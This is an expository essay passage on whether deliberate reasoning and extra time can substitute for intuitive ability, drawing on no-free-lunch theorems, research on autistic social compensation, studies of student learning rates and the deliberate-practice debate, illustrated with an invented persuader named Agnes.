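Nobody knows these quantities in advance, so Aenugu suggests treating tedium and frustration as rough evidence that the right-hand side is large. John Napier, for example, complained about the tedium of long multiplications and divisions when he introduced logarithms, which replace them with additions and subtractions. If the story about the fly is true, von Neumann did not find his calculation tedious enough to look for a shortcut.

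The inequality also explains why a concept that saves little on one problem may still be worth having, since its total savings over many later problems can exceed the resources it requires. But the historical cases are only suggestive, and Aenugu acknowledges that nobody has established a causal link between boredom and the invention of new concepts. Aenugu also deliberately leaves open how people come up with candidate concepts. If some people are much better at this than others, the talent for finding concepts could itself be a specialised ability with a very large exchange rate.

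### The no free lunch theorem

Learning concepts from old problems helps with new ones only if the two have something in common. The no free lunch theorem describes what happens when they don't. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state it for a finite set of options and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is a rule f that assigns a score to every option, and the searcher learns an option's score only by trying it. Take any two search methods a and b that never try the same option twice, any number of trials m, any measure of performance and any value k of that measure. Then

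number of problems on which a achieves k after m trials = number of problems on which b achieves k after m trials.

If every possible problem is equally likely, all methods do equally well on average. Suppose Agnes has three opening lines, about workload, price and prestige, and each either works or fails, which gives eight possible combinations. Whatever order she uses, her first line works in four of them, she needs the second in two and the third in one, and no line works in the last. Changing the order after a failure makes no difference, because she learns nothing about the other lines when one fails.

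That stops being true when the options are related. If lines about workload and staffing tend to succeed or fail together, someone who has failed with one of them should try price next. Igel and Toussaint report a more precise theorem for problems drawn from a smaller set, where each is equally likely. The methods tie if and only if shuffling the scores among the options always gives a problem that is also in the set. Even a modest restriction, such as a rule that neighbouring options cannot differ by the largest possible amount, breaks this condition. Most practical problems have a restriction of this kind.

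A no-free-lunch theorem also holds for learning. Averaged over all ways of sorting things into two classes, every learner gets 50 per cent of unseen examples right. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) notes that the result concerns algorithms that use only data, and criticises the assumption that all learning situations are equally likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, show that this assumption fits real problems badly. Under it, almost all datasets are patternless, so no short program could reproduce them, whereas real datasets compress well. They also rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays as images and trained neural networks designed for vision on them. The networks still learned patterns that provably held beyond the training data. This is good evidence that quite different problems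 share enough structure for one learner to do well on many of them, at least among the problems that people collect data on.

David Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems, warns against dismissing them too quickly. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he argues that a method's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on, and that saying real problems are not all equally likely doesn't show which method fits them. For example, scientists often choose between learning algorithms by testing them on data held back from training. Without some assumption about the world, choosing the algorithm that did worst on the test would be just as good.

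Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue against the idea of general intelligence. The theorem does rule out a method that beats all others on every possible problem. They also argue that a system meant to handle everything computable would have to spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks, leaving almost none for each. This separate argument assumes that work on one task contributes nothing to the next, which is often false. DreamCoder, for example, learned a single vocabulary for all its text-editing tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues' more modest claim, that a system devoted to one task can usually beat an equally large system that also handles unrelated ones, is much more plausible. The irrelevant concepts in the table illustrate why.

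Levin search can come within a fixed factor of the best method on every problem even if no method is better than any other on average, because most of the problems in the theorem have no pattern. Any program that picks out the solution to one of them is about as long as the solution itself, so the factor 2^l(p) is about as large as the number of options. Levin's guarantee still holds for these problems, but the factor is too large for it to be useful.

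The theorem means that any ranking of minds by how well they search depends on which problems count. If every possible problem counts equally, they all tie. A single measure of intelligence can still be informative, but only for a stated range of problems, so somebody has to choose how to weight the tasks.

### When there is only one chance

All these search methods need a reliable check and many trials, and Agnes has neither. Testing 2^20 approaches on the colleague in ten-minute conversations would take about 20 years without a break, but she gets only one conversation. Even if she got a second, it would not be a trial of the same problem, because the colleague would remember the first.

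Agnes therefore has to search in her head or on paper, using a model of how the colleague would react. Because the model replaces the check, its mistakes become a serious problem. Suppose it wrongly approves one bad approach in every thousand. If she runs a million approaches through it and only one would work, about a thousand bad ones also pass, and she has almost no chance of picking the right one. Searching longer with the same model produces more false successes. But if her concepts have already narrowed the possibilities to three, the same model is good enough.

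Agnes can improve the model by thinking, but only up to a point. Achille and Soatto restrict their main results to tasks with a known way to check a solution, and say that when the measure of success is unknown, the solver must learn it from data. They also show why thinking cannot replace data by describing a simple world with endless facts, each settled in advance by a coin toss. A few of these facts come up constantly and most come up rarely. Someone who has encountered a fact can use it forever, but no amount of reasoning reveals one they haven't encountered. Facts about people are less arbitrary than coin tosses, and general rules help with many of them, including the explicit rules that some autistic people use in social situations. But if the colleague's team had a disastrous changeover three years ago, Agnes has to hear about it, because she can't deduce it from general principles.

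AI developers can buy this kind of data in bulk. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes a model trained on 56,283 conversations about 707 political issues to predict how much a person's beliefs would change at each turn. A system can use such a model to estimate how persuasive a reply would be before giving it. Agnes would need between four and five years of full-time work to hold that many conversations at ten minutes each. She would then know a lot about how people generally respond to political arguments, but still rather little about one colleague's worries over a new supplier.

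The conversation also provides data. If the colleague replies 20 times, and each reply lets Agnes rule out half of the remaining possibilities, she can narrow a million down to one in a single meeting. Her prepared question, which separates three explanations, uses one of those replies. To use all 20, she would have to interpret each reply and choose the next question within a couple of seconds, which Bruno finds easy.

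## Replacing social intuition with explicit reasoning

Agnes is invented, but some autistic people describe handling conversations much as she does, consciously working out what others seem to grasp without effort. Psychologists often trace the social difficulties of autism to trouble with theory of mind, the capacity to work out what others believe, want or intend. Someone who finds this hard and still gets on well with people may be achieving the same result in a different way. Autism is therefore the most direct human test of the substitution claim.

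Livingston and Happé (2017), in *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders*, call this compensation, which they define as any process that improves a person's outward behaviour while the underlying difficulty persists. Livingston, Colvert and colleagues (2018), in *Good social skills despite poor theory of mind*, give the example of someone who has trouble telling jokes from lies. That person could hide the difficulty by laughing when others laugh, or compensate by adopting a conscious rule that a statement that isn't literally true is probably a joke if the speaker is laughing and probably a lie otherwise. Agnes relies on abstractions of this kind. The rule takes little time to apply, but it gives the wrong answer for a deadpan joke or a liar who laughs.

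Compensation can be shallow or deep. Shallow compensation includes making deliberate eye contact and copying other people. Livingston and Happé compare it to a blind person's white stick, which helps with avoiding obstacles but does not otherwise imitate sight. They expect such strategies to fail in unfamiliar situations and when the person is tired or stressed. Deep compensation is more like echolocation, which gives a detailed picture of the surroundings by a different route from sight. Someone who compensated deeply could work out what others were thinking well enough to pass tests of theory of mind, though perhaps more slowly. Only deep compensation would be substitution in the full sense, where the result is the same but takes longer to reach. Shallow compensation gives worse results or works only on some tasks.

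Good social behaviour alone doesn't show that someone is compensating, because the original difficulty may have gone away or the ability may have developed late. Researchers therefore have to measure both the behaviour and the ability that normally supports it, and look for people who behave well socially even though that ability is weak.

### High and low compensators

Livingston and colleagues did this with 136 adolescents aged 10 to 15, of whom 101 met the full criteria for autism and 35 had milder autistic traits. They found the participants through a large twin study rather than clinics, which people who compensate well may never visit.

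To test theory of mind, the researchers showed each adolescent four animations in which one triangle tries to influence what another triangle thinks or feels. Learned rules about faces or laughter are little help here because the triangles have no faces and don't laugh. The adolescents described what was happening, and raters gave each description up to two points, for a maximum of eight. A trained observer also rated each adolescent's social behaviour in a one-to-one session, with higher scores for more visible difficulty.

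The researchers then divided the group by theory of mind and by social behaviour. They counted theory of mind as poor if the score was 4 or below, the median for 75 comparable non-autistic adolescents. They counted social behaviour as good if the observer's score was 7 or below, the median for the autistic group. The 42 adolescents with poor theory of mind and good social behaviour were the "high compensators", and the 40 who did poorly on both were the "low compensators". In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. Researchers usually want it below .05.

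| Average score | High compensators | Low compensators | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind (out of 8) | 2.7 | 2.2 | .09 |
| Observed social difficulty | 4.4 | 12.1 | differs by design |
| IQ | 94.6 | 85.5 | .032 |
| Verbal IQ | 92.7 | 84.1 | .028 |
| Non-verbal IQ | 97.5 | 89.2 | .071 |
| Executive function (out of 100) | 83.5 | 74.8 | .022 |
| Anxiety, self-reported (out of 108) | 31.3 | 23.3 | .054 |
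| Anxiety, reported by parents (out of 108) | 26.7 | 24.2 | .42 |

The groups still differed in executive function (the ability to plan, hold back impulses and switch between ideas) after the researchers allowed for verbal IQ. These results would be expected if general abilities can partly stand in for theory of mind. But the groups' average IQs differ by only about half a standard deviation, so if one adolescent were picked at random from each group, the high compensator would have the higher IQ about 63 per cent of the time. The title of King's College London's press release, *High IQ autistic people learn social skills at a price*, is misleading. The high compensators' average IQ was 94.6, below the population average of 100, so compensating apparently doesn't require exceptional intelligence.

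Another 54 adolescents had good theory of mind. Among them, those with good and poor social behaviour did not differ significantly in IQ or executive function. Livingston and colleagues conclude that these abilities matter particularly when theory of mind is poor. The evidence for this is rather weak, because the groups were smaller (34 and 20) and still differed by 6.6 points in non-verbal IQ, compared with 8.3 between high and low compensators.

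The study also took its measurements at one time, so it can't show that intelligence led to better social behaviour. Children who get on well with others early in life may have more opportunities to learn the things that IQ tests measure. The observer's session took place in a quiet setting with one trained adult, where it is easy to compensate. But parents, who see their children in many situations, also reported fewer social difficulties among the high compensators.

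A more basic problem is that nobody observed how the adolescents decided what to say or do. The study identifies people whose behaviour is better than their theory-of-mind score predicts, and explicit reasoning is only one possible explanation. The test used only four animations, so some adolescents may have scored below their true ability. The threshold for poor theory of mind was also so lenient that at least half of the non-autistic adolescents would have met it.

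### How much longer it takes

If people are reasoning their way to social judgements, they should need more time. In *A Quick Measure of Theory of Mind in Autistic Adults*, Brewer, Young and colleagues (2021) timed 96 autistic and 75 non-autistic adults who watched short filmed scenes and chose one of four explanations for each, as quickly and accurately as they could. Explaining six of the scenes required social understanding, such as recognising sarcasm or a white lie, and explaining another six required physical reasoning.

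The autistic adults got an average of 4.2 social scenes right, against 5.3 for the non-autistic adults, but 51 of the autistic adults scored five or six. Comparing these 51 with the 64 non-autistic adults who did equally well shows roughly how response time changes when explicit reasoning replaces social intuition. The times below are for correct answers, adjusted for age.

| Social scene | Autistic adults (seconds) | Non-autistic adults (seconds) | Ratio |
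|---|---|---|---|
| Bunnies | 10.4 | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| Party | 16.7 | 13.8 | 1.2 |
| Crying man | 7.3 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
| Burglar | 11.8 | 7.9 | 1.5 |
| Hat | 8.7 | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Spaghetti | 10.2 | 6.8 | 1.5 |

The differences for "Party" and "Crying man" were small enough to be due to chance. All the ratios are far below the 25 in the story of Agnes and Bruno, but the task was much easier than hers. The participants knew there was something to explain and chose from four explanations. Timing started only when these appeared, so it excluded any thinking during the film. Even so, a ratio of 1.5 can add three or four seconds, which is too long a pause in many conversations.

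The extra time did not clearly improve accuracy. In the two groups together, slower people tended to score slightly lower on the social scenes. But people take longer over what they find difficult, so this doesn't mean that time is useless. Changing the time limit is a better test. In *Compensation and Theory of Mind*, Allen (2020) did this with 381 people recruited online, who judged mental states from photographs of eyes. Cutting the time for each answer from 20 seconds to 5 made the task harder. But Allen had no autistic group, so the result can't show whether a time limit lowers scores more for people who compensate than for others.

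Brewer and colleagues also found that, among participants who took a full IQ test, IQ was almost unrelated to scores on the social scenes (a correlation of 0.01), although it did predict scores on the physical ones (0.32). Most of these participants were not autistic, but the link between vocabulary and social scores was similarly weak among the 65 autistic participants who took a vocabulary test instead. These results fit poorly with the idea that intelligence compensates for a lack of social intuition, though the study left out people with low verbal ability and many participants had nearly perfect social scores.

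The autistic adults also tended to be overconfident. When they were 90 to 100 per cent sure of an answer about a social scene, they were right only about 80 per cent of the time, whereas the non-autistic adults were about as accurate as they expected. A person who doesn't realise that an answer is doubtful has no reason to spend more time on it. Autistic adults who scored five or six were not overconfident in this way.

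The slowness may not be specifically social, since the autistic adults were also slower on most of the physical scenes. In *Autistic Adults Show Similar Performance and Sensitivity to Social Cues* (2022), autistic adults took longer to judge what they themselves could see as well as what someone else could see. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Emotion recognition deficits in children and adolescents with autism spectrum disorder*, found that autistic children recognised emotions half a standard deviation more slowly than typically developing children, but not significantly more slowly than children with other neurodevelopmental conditions. Some autistic people may prefer to think carefully before answering any question.

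Livingston, Shah and Happé (2023), in *Linearly integrating speed and accuracy to measure individual differences*, tried to separate the social part. They showed 237 adults, 72 of them autistic, pairs of cartoons in which only one of the two was still funny, and asked them to pick it. In half of the pairs the joke depended on what a character thought, and in the other half on something physical. Each person's score on each kind of cartoon combined speed and errors:

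score = average time for correct answers + proportion of errors × (S_time / S_error),

where S_time and S_error are the standard deviations of that person's times and errors. The last factor converts errors into time, so that someone can't get a good score by guessing quickly or by taking forever.

After allowing for scores on the physical cartoons, general ability, age and sex, an autism diagnosis added about 0.8 seconds to the score on the mental-state cartoons, which averaged just under 10 seconds. A diagnosis made no significant difference to scores on the physical cartoons. Autism therefore seems to bring a specifically social disadvantage, but on this task it was only about 8 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether people were slower because they used explicit reasoning or because their social intuition worked less efficiently.

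### A parallel in reading

Livingston and Happé modelled their account of compensation partly on dyslexia, which usually involves difficulty processing the sounds of words. Some people with dyslexia read normally by adulthood, and researchers call them "compensated dyslexics". Sensitive tests, such as naming pictures quickly, show that these people still have difficulty with sounds. They seem to read by other means, such as matching an unfamiliar word to a familiar one with similar spelling, forming visual images, or working out a word from its context. Brain scans support this, showing less activity than usual in areas that process sounds and more in areas that other readers use less.

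These readers are slower than others under a time limit and have more trouble in a noisy room. Otherwise the substitution works well, partly because a page of text stays the same however long someone looks at it. In Italian, where spelling follows pronunciation closely, few children are slow to learn to read, although tests can still identify those with dyslexia. The resources needed to offset the same underlying difficulty can therefore vary greatly between languages.

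### Noticing without a prompt

Most of these tests ask people about someone else's mind, whereas in ordinary life people have to realise for themselves that they need to think about it. *Social cognitive impairment and autism* (2016) describes a 2009 study in which Atsushi Senju and colleagues recorded where adults looked during a film. In the film, an actor watches a puppet put a ball in one of two boxes. A phone rings and the actor turns away, and the puppet then moves the ball and finally removes it altogether. Viewers who follow the actor's beliefs should look at the box where the actor will expect to find the ball. The autistic adults showed no such preference, even though they did as well as non-autistic adults on tests that asked directly about people's beliefs.

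This result became influential, but the method has proved unreliable. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) repeated an earlier version with 160 toddlers and found no evidence that they anticipated what the actor would do. Two of the original researchers took part. *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated* (2019) reports that the expected pattern mostly did not appear in adults either. If non-autistic people don't reliably look at the right box, autistic people's failure to do so means little.

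Wu, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do autistic adults spontaneously reason about belief?*, improved the test by using more trials and adding films in which the actor's belief was true. They scored each person's gaze from −1 to 1, where 0 meant no preference and a positive score meant looking more at the box that matched the actor's belief. When the belief was false and the object was gone, 30 non-autistic adults averaged 0.19 and 32 autistic adults averaged 0.07, which was not reliably different from 0. But the gap between the groups was not significantly larger for false beliefs than for true ones, so the study doesn't establish a particular difficulty with false beliefs. The same people also read stories and explained what the characters meant. The autistic adults scored 13.3 out of 16 and the non-autistic adults 13.6, and the two groups took almost the same time to read each story (29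 and 27 seconds respectively).

*Spontaneous theory of mind in autism* (Onda, Ichwansyah and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer difference, though with only 20 people in each group. Participants had to pull a lever towards an object as soon as it reappeared. Non-autistic adults were 68 milliseconds faster when it reappeared where an animated character wrongly expected it than when it reappeared where neither they nor the character expected it. For autistic adults the difference was only 6 milliseconds. The instructions did not involve the character's belief, so it would have affected only people who were keeping track of it anyway.

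*Explicit versus implicit social cognition testing in autism spectrum disorder* (Callenmark, Kjellin and colleagues, 2014) reports a similar result from a simpler experiment that didn't measure gaze or reaction times. In it, 19 autistic and 19 non-autistic adolescents judged how strange most people would find various kinds of behaviour. The groups did equally well on multiple-choice questions. When they were then asked to explain their answers in their own words, the autistic adolescents mentioned people's thoughts and feelings about five times on average, and the others about seven times. The autistic adolescents may have been able to reason about other minds but less inclined to do so without a prompt.

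This would be a problem for Agnes. She can spend two evenings working out the colleague's motives because she already knows that the colleague is undecided and that the vote matters. Bruno notices the colleague's worry about extra work without planning to look for it. Agnes could make a rule of asking herself what the other person is thinking after every remark, but she would have to do this in all her conversations, including the many in which there is nothing to notice. The effort she needs to replace this part of Bruno's ability therefore depends on how much time she spends with people, as well as on how many problems she has to solve.

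### Misunderstanding in both directions

The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that these social difficulties are mutual, since non-autistic people also find it hard to understand autistic people. He called this the "double empathy problem". On this view, an autistic person who compensates is doing extra work to overcome a difficulty that both sides have.

The way psychologists score their tests supports this objection to some extent. In the multiple-choice test that Callenmark and colleagues used, the correct answer was whatever most non-autistic participants chose. Autistic people also vary a lot. *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind* (2019) collects statements by researchers that difficulties with theory of mind are universal in autism. But when Brewer and colleagues tested 96 autistic adults, 26 got every social scene right.

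Direct tests of Milton's idea have had mixed results. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story along a chain. Chains of autistic people preserved the details as well as chains of non-autistic people did, while mixed chains lost more, as Milton's argument predicts. But when Crompton and colleagues repeated the experiment with many more people in 2025, the mixed chains did no worse. Both studies suggest that autistic people can communicate effectively with each other, but passing on a story is a fairly structured task and may not reveal the misunderstandings that arise in unplanned conversation.

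The objection is weaker for the experiments with hidden objects, because a belief about where a ball is does not depend on social conventions. It matters a great deal for persuasion. If Milton is right, how long Agnes needs depends on the colleague as well as on her. She might need 25 times as long as Bruno to persuade one colleague, but less time than he does to persuade another who thinks as she does. There would then be no single exchange rate even for winning one person's vote, and calling Bruno "good with people" would partly mean that he resembles most of the people he meets.

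### Effort as well as time

The times in these experiments may understate how much effort compensation takes. Livingston and Happé suggest that it uses general resources, such as attention and planning, that people also need for other things. Agnes might reply to the colleague almost as quickly as Bruno and still have less attention left for what she wants to say about the supplier. Autistic people often describe compensating as tiring. One young man, Russell Lehmann, attributed the improvement in his symptoms to "nothing but grueling, demanding, exhausting work".

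Compensation may also contribute to the higher anxiety among high compensators, but the evidence is weak. The difference in anxiety just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not appear in the parents' reports. Livingston and colleagues suggest that parents may have underestimated their children's anxiety. Anxious adolescents may also try harder to fit in, in which case anxiety would be a cause of compensation rather than a result.

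Explicit reasoning can therefore often replace social intuition when there is a definite question to answer, and it may take little extra time. There is less reason to think it can replace the habit of noticing what other people think while doing something else. How much this matters depends partly on the setting. Livingston and Happé suggest that explicit social rules make compensation easier, much as regular spelling helps Italian children with dyslexia. If the department asked everyone to write down their concerns a week before the vote, Agnes could read that the colleague was worried about extra work instead of having to notice it.

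## Practice and the time people need to learn

Agnes could also practise with people until she no longer needed to spend two evenings on each conversation. The psychologist John B. Carroll, who later became known for a three-level hierarchy of mental abilities, put the question of how long such learning takes at the centre of his account of education. His 1963 paper *A Model of School Learning* defined a learner's aptitude for a task as the time that person needs to master it under good teaching. On this definition, someone with little aptitude for algebra needs a long time to learn it.

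Huitt (2006), in *Overview of Classroom Processes*, gives Carroll's formula as

degree of learning = f(time spent / time needed).

Five variables determine the time a learner needs and the time they spend. The time needed depends on aptitude, the quality of the teaching and the learner's ability to understand it. The time spent depends on opportunity, which is the time allowed, and perseverance, which is the time the learner is willing to put in, and it cannot exceed the smaller of the two. Suppose Agnes needs 40 hours to learn to negotiate. Her course offers 30, but she gives up after 20. She has spent half the time she needs, and a longer course would not help her.

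The educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom turned this into a method called mastery learning. Schools usually give all students the same time and accept varying results, but Bloom wanted to give each student enough time to reach a set standard. He concluded that nearly everyone could master most school material given enough time and suitable help, which is the finite grade of reduction applied to people. He also claimed that under good conditions most students come to learn at very similar rates, which would bring many exchange rates close to 1. Carroll's definition can't settle either claim, because one can always describe a person who never masters algebra as needing infinite time.

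### How much learning rates differ

*An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) tested Bloom's second claim with 1.3 million answers from tutoring programs, online courses and educational games. The answers came from 6,946 students of maths, science and languages, from late primary school to university. The researchers divided each subject into small "knowledge components", such as knowing to multiply before subtracting in 30 − 2 × 8, and counted how often each student had practised each one.

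Their model uses log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. An even chance is 0 and an 80 per cent chance is 1.39. For student i who has already practised component k on T occasions,

log odds of a right answer = (θ + θ_i + β_k) + (δ + δ_i + γ_k) × T.

The first bracket is the starting level and the second is the learning rate. Each is the sum of an overall average, an adjustment for the student and an adjustment for the component.

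After lectures and reading, the typical student started at about 65 per cent correct. Each attempt added 0.09 log odds, or about 2.5 percentage points at first. The typical student needed about seven attempts to reach 80 per cent, which the researchers counted as mastery. The table compares students at different points in the distribution, first by starting level and then by learning rate.

| Percentile | Correct at the start | Attempts to reach 80% from that start | Gain per attempt (percentage points) | Attempts to reach 80% at that rate |
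|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 55% | 13.1 | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| 50th | 66% | 6.5 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 75th | 75% | 3.7 | 2.6 | 6.9 |

A student with a low starting level needed 3.6 times as many attempts as one with a high starting level, but a slow learner needed only 1.1 times as many as a fast one. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, the researchers had hoped to find fast learners and study how they learned.

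If two students learn at the same rate, the one who starts behind needs a fixed number of extra attempts to reach the same level as the other. The ratio of their total attempts therefore depends on the level they are aiming for. The figures below are calculated from the model for students who start at 55 and 75 per cent and both gain 0.09 log odds per attempt.

| Target | Attempts from 55% | Attempts from 75% | Difference | Ratio |
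|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 | 3 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 22 | 12 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 49 | 39 | 10 | 1.3 |

The constant-ratio grade fails here even though the students differ only in their starting level. Koedinger and colleagues mention an example of such a head start from experiments on mental rotation, in which people imagine how an object would look if turned. The learning curves of children and adults match if the adults have had about 2,000 more attempts beforehand.

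Other data show a similar pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, fitted the model to more than 15,000 students on six maths topics. They work for the company that makes the tutoring program, so they have an interest in the result, but the sample is large and the students used the program in ordinary lessons. From their figures, a student at the 75th percentile of learning rate improved about 1.04 times as fast as one at the 25th on the areas of composite shapes, and 1.3 times as fast on the parts of quadrilaterals. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports that university chemistry students started at widely different levels but had nearly parallel learning curves.

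None of this shows whether one person's extra practice is a fixed multiple of another's across subjects. Testing this would require following the same people through several subjects, but Koedinger and colleagues analysed each dataset separately. Within a subject, their model gives each student a single adjustment to the learning rate that applies to every component. It can't represent a student who is quick at fractions and slow at geometry, so it can't be used to show that specialised abilities don't exist. Learning rates also varied more in the language datasets than in maths or science, which is a reason to be careful about extending the result to dealing with people.

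### Two criticisms of the learning-rate result

In *Critique of Paper*, the maths teacher Justin Skycak objects that a high starting level may be a sign of fast learning. Students heard a lecture or read an explanation before they began to practise. If one student understood it at once and another hardly followed it, the first would start at 75 per cent and the second at 55, and the model would record the difference as one in starting level. Koedinger and colleagues think the likely cause of such differences is earlier experience, such as having a parent who talks about fractions while making pancakes. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

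Skycak describes a boy he taught for an hour a week. The boy did about 400 problems to prepare for an advanced calculus exam and got the top mark of 5. Five pupils in Skycak's accelerated class, who had daily lessons, did about 4,000 problems each and averaged 3.6. This suggests that they needed at least ten times as many problems as the boy to reach the same mark, but the comparison rests on one exceptional boy, who had already spent three years talking about maths with his teacher.

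Skycak also argues that the learning rates differ more than the paper's title implies, since a gain of 2.6 points per attempt is 1.5 times a gain of 1.7. He puts the ratio at two in log odds. The published numbers are not fully consistent with each other, because each is a median taken separately across datasets. The typical gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 0.018 log odds around an average of 0.09, which gives a ratio of only about 1.2.

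A more serious problem is that the estimates depend on which attempts the researchers include. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) reproduced the original results on 26 of the 27 datasets, then refitted the model to each student's first ten attempts at each component. In the 20 datasets where they could compare the two fits, the estimated spread of starting levels hardly changed, but the spread of learning rates rose by a median of 118 per cent.

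There are several possible reasons. Many tutoring programs move students on once they reach a set standard, so slower students leave longer records. People also tend to improve quickly at first and then level off, so a straight line through 100 attempts mostly describes the flat part. In one university dataset, only 16 per cent of the records were longer than ten attempts, but they contained 80 per cent of the answers. Short records also make estimation harder. Lee and colleagues don't say how much each reason contributes.

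The average learning rate rose as well, so the ratio between fast and slow learners grew by less than 118 per cent. If learning rates follow a bell curve, the typical figures imply that a student at the 75th percentile learned about 1.5 times as fast as one at the 25th on the full data, and about twice as fast over the first ten attempts. The 1.5 figure is above 1.2 because the original method pulls each student's estimate towards the average, especially when there is little data. A ratio of two is substantial, but far smaller than the word "talent" usually suggests.

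### What hours of practice explain

These students were learning small pieces of school subjects over hours or weeks, whereas becoming an expert takes years. The best-known research on expertise began with a 1993 study in which the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues asked violinists at different levels to estimate how much deliberate practice they had done. Deliberate practice means structured activity designed specifically to improve performance. By the age of 20, the best group had averaged more than 10,000 hours, the good group about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600. Ericsson and his colleagues argued that practice could explain exceptional performance without appealing to innate talent.

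Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants to see how strongly hours of practice correlated with performance. The table's middle column gives the share of the variance in performance that practice explains, which is the square of the correlation. The last column converts the correlation into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one who has practised more also performs better, assuming that practice and performance both follow bell curves.

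| Field | Differences explained by practice | Chance that the one who practised more is better |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 67% |
| Music | 21% | 65% |
| Sports | 18% | 64% |
| Education | 4% | 57% |
| Professions | under 1% | 52% |

These percentages measure the share of the differences in skill between people that practice explains, not how much practice helps. If every violinist had practised for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though none of them could play without it. The figure for professions also comes from only 321 people. But the results count against the idea that experts differ in skill mainly because some have practised for longer. Errors in measuring practice and skill lower the percentages somewhat. In a separate analysis that allowed for such errors, Hambrick and colleagues found that practice explained about a third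 of the differences in skill in chess and music.

Ericsson (2016) objected that a later analysis of sport, *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports* (Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick, 2016), added up hours of almost anything connected with a sport, including group activities, competitions and watching games on television. By deliberate practice he meant individual training on tasks that a teacher has chosen, with a clear goal and immediate feedback. Macnamara and co-authors replied in *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016) that his criticism contained contradictions, omissions and errors.

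Ericsson has a point, since an hour in front of the television is unlikely to teach as much as an hour with a good teacher, and counting both as practice would weaken any correlation. However, a stricter definition makes his theory harder to apply outside fields such as classical music, because few people have a teacher who designs their practice at work. Practice explained 20 per cent of the differences in studies that interviewed people about their past, but only 5 per cent in studies that recorded practice as it happened. Different fields used different methods, so this comparison is rough, but one possible explanation is that successful people overestimate how much they practised.

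A correlation can also exaggerate the effect of practice. Macnamara and colleagues cite the psychologist Robert Sternberg's suggestion that people give up activities they do badly. The best violinists may have practised for 10,000 hours partly because they were already improving quickly.

### Chess masters and people who stop improving

Chess gives a more direct estimate of an exchange rate, because players have ratings and "master" is a definite standard. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found in 2007 that total practice among master-level players ranged from just over 3,000 hours to more than 23,000, according to Macnamara and colleagues. At 20 hours a week, that is about three years for the fastest player and 22 for the slowest. The slowest needed nearly eight times as many hours as the fastest, if both counted the same kinds of practice and remembered their hours accurately.

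This range includes only people who became masters. A player who has practised for 20,000 hours without becoming one might need another 1,000 hours or might never succeed, and we can't tell which from their record so far. Leaving such players out makes the exchange rate look smaller than it is, but including them doesn't give a correct figure, because the time they need is unknown.

*Student Attainment of Proficiency in a Clinical Skill*, a very small study, shows the same difficulty. Six students practised a clinical procedure up to 60 times. Three became proficient, after 26, 32 and 48 attempts, and three did not. When the researchers accepted a higher failure rate, five of the six passed, after 18 to 55 attempts. Whether a student appears unable to learn a skill can therefore depend on the standard used.

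The tutoring data contain signs of a ceiling too. In two courses on fractions, Lee and colleagues found that the average improvement per attempt was almost zero in records with more than ten attempts, compared with 0.14 and 0.13 log odds in shorter records. Some of the students with long records may already have been close to perfect. Others were probably "wheel-spinning", education researchers' term for practising repeatedly without getting better. More time on the same exercises would not help them, though a different explanation might. This fits Carroll's model, in which better teaching reduces the time needed, but it means that the time a person needs depends on the teaching as well as the person.

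Koedinger and colleagues are much more optimistic. They say that a learner in good conditions who takes the many opportunities required will master advanced calculus. However, their students had met the entry requirements for their courses, and most of the practice was on material much easier than advanced calculus. Skycak has seen pupils who had mastered all the earlier topics struggle for a long time with the idea that a derivative is the slope of a tangent, which others grasped immediately. Both views are guesses about what would happen with far more practice than most people ever do.

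### Practising with people

The tutoring programs immediately marked each answer right or wrong, explained mistakes and set another problem of the same kind. Ordinary conversation mostly lacks this help. If a colleague loses interest in what Agnes is saying, he may hide it, and he probably won't tell her which remark was to blame. A year of meetings might give her only a few attempts she can learn from.

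Macnamara and colleagues also found that practice explained less of the difference in people's performance when a task was less predictable. It accounted for 24 per cent in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 per cent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 per cent in unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. They didn't place persuasion on this scale, but persuading a colleague, who can change the subject or take offence, seems closer to the unpredictable end. The low figure for unpredictable tasks may mean that other abilities matter more in them, or that most hours spent on them teach people very little. If the second explanation is right, Agnes might gain a lot from rehearsing with Bruno, who could stop her and say what had just gone wrong.

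One kind of rehearsal is unlikely to improve everything. Koedinger and colleagues predicted students' progress better when they counted practice on each small component of a subject than when they treated the subject as one general skill. Social skill may also have separate components, so that learning to spot reluctance does little to help someone calm an angry person.

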